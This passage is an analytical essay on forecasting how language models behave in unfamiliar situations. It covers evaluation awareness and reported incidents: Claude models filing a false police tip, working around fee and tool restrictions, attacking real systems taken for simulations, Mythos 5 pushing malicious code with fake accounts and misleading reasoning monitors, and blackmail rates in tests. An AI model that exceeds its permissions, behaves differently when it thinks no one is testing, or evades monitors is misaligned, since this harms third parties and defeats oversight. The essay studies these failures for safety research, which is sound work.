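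The usual alternative explanation is that models do worse as questions become less like their training data. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes AI performance as uneven, with areas of competence and areas of high error. Under the alternative explanation, the high-error areas are where the training data was thin. The two explanations make different predictions about, for example, a language model that accounts for strength but leaves out equipment.

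| Question | If equipment is missing from its model | If unfamiliarity causes its errors |
|---|---|---|
| Rowing, ordinary oars | Right | Right |
| Rowing, old oars | Estimate too low | Mostly right |
| Invented sport, ordinary equipment | Right | Often wrong |
| Invented sport, poor equipment | Estimate too low | Often wrong, in no particular direction |

The size of the error should also be predictable, as it was in the earlier rowing example. Forgetting the old oars affected the reasoner's choice of teammate only when the candidates were closely matched. Similarly, the game-playing agents whose simulators got a counter wrong could still play well. A faulty model could therefore seem sound to someone who checks only its decisions, until a close choice comes up.

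In a controlled experiment, errors clustered around close cases like these. Tsiokos (2026), in *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?*, trained very small networks to predict a sequence of boards. Only one total on each board matters, and it places the board in a low (12 or less), middle (13 to 23) or high (24 or more) category. In one set of three networks, 433 of the 473 misclassified boards had totals of 11 to 13 or 23 to 25, although fewer than 4% of all boards have such totals. Training on more boards near the cutoffs didn't reliably fix the errors, so a shortage of examples can't be the whole explanation.

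A network can have the right variable and still fail. Tsiokos gave some networks the exact totals. They misread at most two boards when each possible total had its own input, but between 10 and 317 when the same totals came as ordinary numbers.

This is evidence that errors can follow the structure of a task, but weak evidence for situation models. Boards with totals of 12 and 13 also look alike, so a system that compares new boards with remembered ones would confuse them too. Tsiokos also examined 42 failures on longer sequences, and 19 of them remain unexplained.

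A comparison is more informative when the structure changes and the surface stays equally unfamiliar. Qwen3.8-27B solved most of the harder scrambled-alphabet puzzles but almost none of those that involved repairing a sequence. The unfamiliar alphabet can't explain that difference, though repair puzzles may also have been rarer in training. The Othello networks' tendency to confuse different boards that allow the same moves also fits the structural account.

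Evidence from everyday reasoning, however, suggests that errors don't depend only on a problem's structure. Studdiford and Lupyan gave people different versions of problems that should depend on the same knowledge. For example, whatever is north of Ali is still north after Ali turns around, but people were right 64% of the time when it was a distant place such as Milwaukee and 58% when it was something nearby such as a painting. People also did better at working backward from an outcome than at predicting it. They often failed to say that soup on the table would get colder, but when told that it got colder after Ali turned on the stove, they usually worked out that it was on the table. If only structure mattered, the two versions of each problem should be about equally hard.

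The situation-model account predicts answers only if researchers say which model they expect people to build before they see the answers. Otherwise, a defender could explain the answers afterward, as with the stew on the table, by saying that people built a different model, in this case a model of a room, where they rarely think in compass directions.

### What a fair test would compare

A fair test would start by finding out what a particular language model leaves out. Researchers could ask it about rowers who won or lost with different oars, repeating each question several times in separate conversations to distinguish consistent omissions from occasional slips. They would then write down predictions of its answers to new questions of all four kinds in the rowing table, including which wrong answers they expect. LeGris and colleagues' method of rebuilding errors as programs could help,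 although they used it only on errors that had already happened. A harder test would be to use a program rebuilt from one error to predict the next.

These forecasts should be compared with strong alternatives. One should use similarity to the training text, which researchers can measure only for models whose training data is public. Others should use the model's confidence, people's guesses and other models' errors on the same questions. Other models' errors may be the hardest to beat, given how well Hunter and colleagues could predict the effects of training from other models. If many models leave out the oars, one model's mistakes will predict another's even if no one knows why. The structural account would then have to do better on questions where the models disagree, or predict the exact wrong answer a model will give.

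Researchers could also supply the missing fact, as Aioanei and colleagues did with their game-playing model. In this case, they would tell the language model that poor equipment slows a team down. Its estimates should improve for old oars and for poor equipment in the invented sport, and stay the same when the equipment is ordinary. If an irrelevant reminder of the same length helps just as much, the missing variable probably didn't cause the errors.

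## Predicting what a model will choose to do in an unfamiliar situation

A reasoner can get every fact about a situation right and still behave badly in it. Suppose the newcomer at the boat race notices before the start that the rival crew has a cracked oar. The newcomer could warn the crew or keep quiet, and a perfect situation model of the race is compatible with either choice. Forecasts of whether a language model will answer correctly therefore don't cover what it will do with what it understands, which is important when it acts for people.

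### Separating the reading from the action

A model's reading of a situation is the part of its situation model that covers what is going on, who could get hurt and what the model is allowed to do. The probability of an action depends on how likely each reading is and on what the model does under that reading:

P(action | input) = Σ P(reading | input) × P(action | reading),

where the sum runs over all the possible readings.

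For example, suppose a model acts properly 99% of the time when it classifies a task as a test and 90% of the time when it classifies the task as real use. Suppose it also classifies 90% of evaluations and 20% of real uses as tests.

| | Takes it for a test (fails 1%) | Takes it for real (fails 10%) | Overall failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluations | 90% | 10% | 1.9% |
| Real uses | 20% | 80% | 8.2% |

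The model fails more than four times as often in real use, although its behaviour under each reading is the same in both rows. If training made it behave perfectly whenever it recognised a test, the failure rate in evaluations would nearly halve, to 1.0%, but the rate in real use would fall only to 8.0%. If the developers instead made their evaluations so realistic that the model took only 20% of them for tests, they would measure a failure rate of 8.2%, which would correctly predict the rate in real use without making the model any safer.

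Models can also behave worse when they think they are being tested. Another model might do something harmful 50% of the time when it thinks a situation is simulated, and 1% of the time when it thinks the situation is real. If it mistakes one in five real situations for simulations, it will do something harmful in 10.8% of real situations.

The formula assumes that once we know the reading, nothing else about the input helps to predict the action. Using it also requires evidence about the reading that doesn't come from the action. An observer who sees only the failure rates of 1.9% and 8.2% can't tell whether the model recognises tests or does worse on real tasks because they are longer. If the only sign that a model took a task for a test is that it behaved well, saying that it thought it was being tested doesn't explain the good behaviour. The formula is informative when researchers can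 measure the reading separately, change it, and see whether the action changes as predicted.

### How well models recognise tests

Language models often recognise that they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. The Decoder reports on a study by MATS and Apollo Research that measured how well models tell tests from real tasks. In scenarios where an AI acts as an agent, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.95, close to perfect. However, a model that can tell the difference may not consider whether it is being tested while it works.

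According to the news pages of the broker Upstox, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.6, which it released in February 2026, reasoned explicitly about whether it was in training or under evaluation. Suspecting that it was had a "moderate effect" on the model's behaviour and generally made it comply more with safety expectations. Anthropic didn't think this effect was hiding important problems, because it had improved its tests and also used interpretability tools and observations from pilot deployments.

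Pilot deployments help because they produce the same mix of readings as real use, but they are bad at catching rare failures. If a model does something seriously wrong once in 10,000 tasks, a pilot of 5,000 tasks has about a 61% chance of missing it.

The Decoder also describes a case in which Opus 4.6 recognised a test and worked to get around it. The same model was more careful in some tests it recognised and less careful in another. Knowing that a model suspects a test may not be enough to predict its behaviour, because suspecting a test of its honesty gives it a reason to be careful, while suspecting a puzzle with a hidden answer key gives it a reason to look for the key.

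### A false tip to the police

It is often hard to tell how a model interpreted its situation. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of unintended action. Claude ran commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past the limits of its web tool. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal.

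Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, was assigned to make up example tasks on random web pages and carry them out. It came across a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and used the tip form to claim that it had seen someone in the area. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that Claude had been told never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, "but the instructions did not rule out form submissions".

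These facts establish Claude's task, but they fit several accounts of how it understood the form. Claude may have taken the page for practice material. It may have recognised a working police form and concluded that the rules allowed it to submit the form. Or it may never have considered who would read the tip. A reminder that the pages were live might prevent the first mistake, and a ban on submitting forms would prevent the second. Preventing the third would require a model that thinks about other people without being reminded to.

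According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic describes most of the behaviours in its report as "persistence", meaning that when Claude can't complete a task as given, it works around a restriction instead of stopping. The term describes the behaviour well but doesn't explain it, so to predict the next case, a forecaster would also need to know whether Claude interpreted a restriction, such as a fee, as a rule or as a technical obstacle.

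### Attacks on real systems in a supposed simulation

Anthropic has much better evidence about four incidents that happened during cybersecurity evaluations. In each evaluation, a Claude model had to retrieve secret data from a target machine in a fictional scenario. The model was told in its prompt that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected, and it attacked real systems. In July 2026, Anthropic explained that Claude appeared to have believed the targets were part of the simulation. In September, Anthropic regretted making such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said it believed.

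The worst incident involved Claude Mythos 5, which published malicious software in a public repository. According to Virtualization Review (2026), the model called its surroundings simulated partly because it didn't recognise the authorities that certified its connections and because the system date was in 2026. The date may have looked wrong because the model's training text was mostly older. If so, a model can mistake something new for something fake, which makes its behaviour in unfamiliar situations especially hard to predict.

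Anthropic first checked whether Mythos 5 could recognise the evidence that the internet was real. Other copies of the model, shown each tool output in isolation, judged 79% of the outputs to come from real systems. But during the run, the model clearly described the evidence as real at only about 1% of its actions. Soon after it settled on its plan, it acknowledged in up to 88% of its answers that its actions might affect real systems, but by action 250 of nearly 1,900, this had fallen to about 15%.

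The researchers then tested whether changing the evidence would change the model's behaviour. Just before the model committed to its plan, they added signs that the connection was real. The share of replies in which the model said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went on to act outside the exercise stayed at about 45%.

The formula makes it possible to work out how much the stated reading mattered. Let x be the probability that the model acts when it says the target may be real, and y the probability that it acts when it doesn't say so. If these probabilities are the same with and without the added evidence, then

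0.11x + 0.89y = 0.45
0.88x + 0.12y = 0.45,

and the only solution is x = y = 0.45. The figures are approximate, so a small effect is possible, but a forecast based on what the model said about its situation would have been nearly worthless here.

When the researchers added a blunter message stating that the host was on the public internet, the model abandoned its original route in every rerun, though in 22% of them it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. So the model's interpretation of its situation does seem to affect its choices when there is no room for doubt. But the model may have treated the message as a warning to stop, not just as information about where it was.

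The timing of instructions also mattered. A reminder to touch only the systems named in the task made Mythos 5 stop 90% of the time when it was the last thing in the context, but only 40% of the time when three of the model's own turns came after it. A forecaster therefore has to consider what the model has just been doing as well as what it knows.

The other two incidents that Anthropic examined closely went differently. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed that the company was part of the exercise because it was reachable and had the same name as the fictional target. Clues that nobody had authorised the attack made the model much less likely to go ahead. An internal research model spent a long time testing its connection and concluded that it was on a complete replica of the internet. It stopped when it realised its mistake, but in most reruns it carried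 on attacking. A forecaster who considered only whether Opus 4.7 believed its target was real would have missed the important question, which was whether it had permission.

### A second investigation and a dispute about newer models

A separate incident occurred in July 2026, during tests in which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had deliberately allowed internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs. AISI (2026) reports that in the most severe case, the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it.

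Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the test as a simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for concluding that its targets were simulated people. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when researchers asked it directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies had similar but less prominent problems.

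The researchers recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. That seems right, because Mythos 5's statements had little to do with its actions. Anthropic also found that its new automatic offline monitors, which read a model's reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning misled them into classifying it as not real.

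Newer models behave better in these tests. In Anthropic's simulated version of its own incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether training has improved what the models do or the models have become more aware that someone is evaluating them. A lower failure rate in a simulation fits both explanations.

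Anthropic also found that the newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. The experiments on Mythos 5 are a good reason not to assume that the models acted because of what they stated, so this finding isn't necessarily reassuring. Anthropic is also cautious about applying the results to the real world.

### Teaching a model how to behave

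Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, studied how to make a model less likely to pursue a goal by harmful means. Their tests give the model a goal in a fictional setting and a chance to pursue it by blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime. They think that older Claude models treated such a prompt as the start of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs in stories often do. As evidence, they report that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the prompt had a name other than Claude.

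The researchers gave Sonnet 4 different kinds of extra training and measured how often it misbehaved.

| Extra training | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 22% |
| Resisting temptations similar to those in the tests | 30 million | 15% |
| Resisting them with more reasoning about ethics | about 30 million | 3% |
| More examples of this last kind | about 85 million | 1% |
| Advising users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

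The advice examples look much less like the tests, because the user faces the dilemma and the AI only talks about it. They worked as well as the largest set with about 1/28 as much text, and they gave the best overall result on a broader automated audit. These results depended heavily on the quality of the advice. Claude had rewritten each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, and without that step the rate of misbehaviour was 19%.

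In other experiments, the researchers trained models on documents about the constitution and on fictional stories of AIs behaving well. This cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. The benefit of the documents also lasted through later reinforcement learning.

Training on examples close to the tests improved the test scores but didn't reduce misbehaviour on audits that the training hadn't targeted. Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose training had included such examples, almost never resorted to blackmail, but it misbehaved in very different situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 did. Kutasov and colleagues think this kind of training suppresses the tested behaviour without fixing the underlying problem. It may teach the model to recognise traps, which would change how it interprets them but not how it behaves elsewhere. The advice examples are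 less likely to teach this, because they contain no trap for the model.

These results come mostly from small and mid-sized models, and the main tests cover only a few fictional situations. Despite the progress on blackmail, agents in Anthropic's later case studies altered records, hid a code change and mislabelled a transcript. The advice experiment therefore shows only that some training can carry over to very different situations.

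### When the same training fits two sets of values

Predicting a model's choices is difficult partly because examples of good behaviour rarely determine which values it learns. Suppose a company trains an assistant on thousands of conversations in which it refuses to help with fraud. These examples fit both the rule "avoid harming people" and the rule "avoid anything a reviewer would mark down". The two rules lead to the same reply in every training conversation, and differ only when the assistant does something no reviewer will see.

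More tests of the same kind can't distinguish the two rules, because the assistant would pass under either. If the rules were equally likely before the tests, they will still be equally likely after a thousand passes. A single case in which the rules lead to different actions would be more informative, provided the assistant didn't realise that a reviewer was watching.

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, found that a model's earlier training can determine which values it learns from later examples. Between pretraining and alignment training, they trained models on synthetic documents discussing a specification of how the model should behave. Two models with identical alignment training could then adopt different values, depending on which specification their documents had discussed.

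Vafa's team studied the same issue in networks that predict orbits, where many laws fitted the new data and the network's existing assumptions determined which one it learned. The result is encouraging for developers because they can choose the documents, and the researchers used this method to reduce misbehaviour substantially. But forecasters need to know more than every example in a model's alignment training to predict how it will behave in a new situation.

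### Whether better understanding leads to better behaviour

Some researchers hope that models will apply their trained values to new situations as they get better at understanding them. A model that values honesty would only have to recognise that an unfamiliar situation calls for honesty. The advice experiment is good evidence for this view, because the model applied what it had learned from talking about other people's dilemmas to its own.

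Others reply that understanding a situation doesn't settle which values apply to it. The two rules about fraud imply different actions in an unsupervised task, however well the assistant understands it. Better understanding also helps a model recognise tests, so its behaviour in them may become less representative just as people come to rely on it more.

A more ambitious version of this reply concerns "value generalisation", which means extending human values to situations where nobody has yet applied them. Its supporters argue that values are harder to extend than factual beliefs. A false belief eventually leads to a wrong prediction, which gives the model a chance to correct it, but values get no such correction from the world. A powerful AI might even predict events well by modelling atoms directly, without any concept of a human being, but it would need that concept to protect humans.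 The supporters conclude that AI systems need an explicit method for extending values, and that developers should build it in before the systems become too capable.

They also stress that language models can discuss ethics well only if the description they start from includes what matters, which is a form of the relevance problem. According to legend, Diogenes mocked Plato's definition of a human as a featherless biped by holding up a plucked chicken. If someone tells a language model that Diogenes is gripping a small, pale fellow and insisting that the fellow is too stupid to be human, the model may argue that the fellow is human without checking whether he is a chicken, because it has misread the situation rather than because its values are bad.

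One objection is that this comparison is unfair, since a bystander sees the chicken and the model gets only a sentence. Giving the model a camera might solve the problem. Supporters answer that systems for describing scenes also fail in unfamiliar surroundings, so the problem would return in another form.

It is also unclear how anyone would check that a system had extended human values correctly, because people may disagree about the right answer in a case nobody has faced before. The supporters hope that a good theory of generalisation would let them test whether a system does at least as well as people. Developing that theory is still a research goal, so it doesn't yet answer the objection. They also accept that their methods would probably make AI systems more capable in general, which would be dangerous if those systems failed to extend human values correctly.

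Part of their case has weakened because the best agents now learn unfamiliar games in fewer moves than the typical person. That part assumes that current AI systems cope badly with new situations unless people keep patching them. The argument about values doesn't depend on this assumption. An agent can learn what a game rewards by playing it, but it can't learn in the same way what people would want in a case they have never considered. An agent that reliably noticed new cases and asked people about them would have much less need to extend values by itself. But Mythos 5 carried on despite many signs that its situation was not the one in its instructions.

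A simpler proposal is for alignment training to include rare, high-stakes decisions, such as whether to evade human control. Critics object that such scenarios tend to look artificial, so a model may mainly learn to recognise tests. The advice examples partly avoid this problem because they look like ordinary conversations.

When developers fix a failure, one side can see progress and the other a patch that won't prevent the next failure. A better measure would be how often models misbehave in a new kind of situation before anyone has trained them on it. If that rate kept falling in real use as well as in tests, the hopeful view would gain support. Anthropic's pre-release testing gave no warning of what Mythos 5 did. The company had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality.

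### Forecasting without knowing the reading

Someone deciding whether to rely on a model can use the formula to put an upper limit on its failure rate, even without knowing how the model will read each situation. The overall rate is a weighted average of the rates under each reading, so it can't be higher than the rate under the worst one. The model in the first example will fail at most 10% of the time, however often it mistakes real tasks for tests. To find that limit for a real model, researchers could make each reading unmistakable, as Anthropic did with its added line about the public internet, and measure how often the model fails under each.

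The limit holds only if the researchers have thought of every relevant way the model could interpret the situation, and Opus 4.7's assumption that a real company was part of the exercise would be easy to overlook. They also have to vary everything else that affects behaviour. Mythos 5 failed to stop 10% of the time when a reminder was the last thing in its context, but 60% of the time when the same reminder came three turns earlier.
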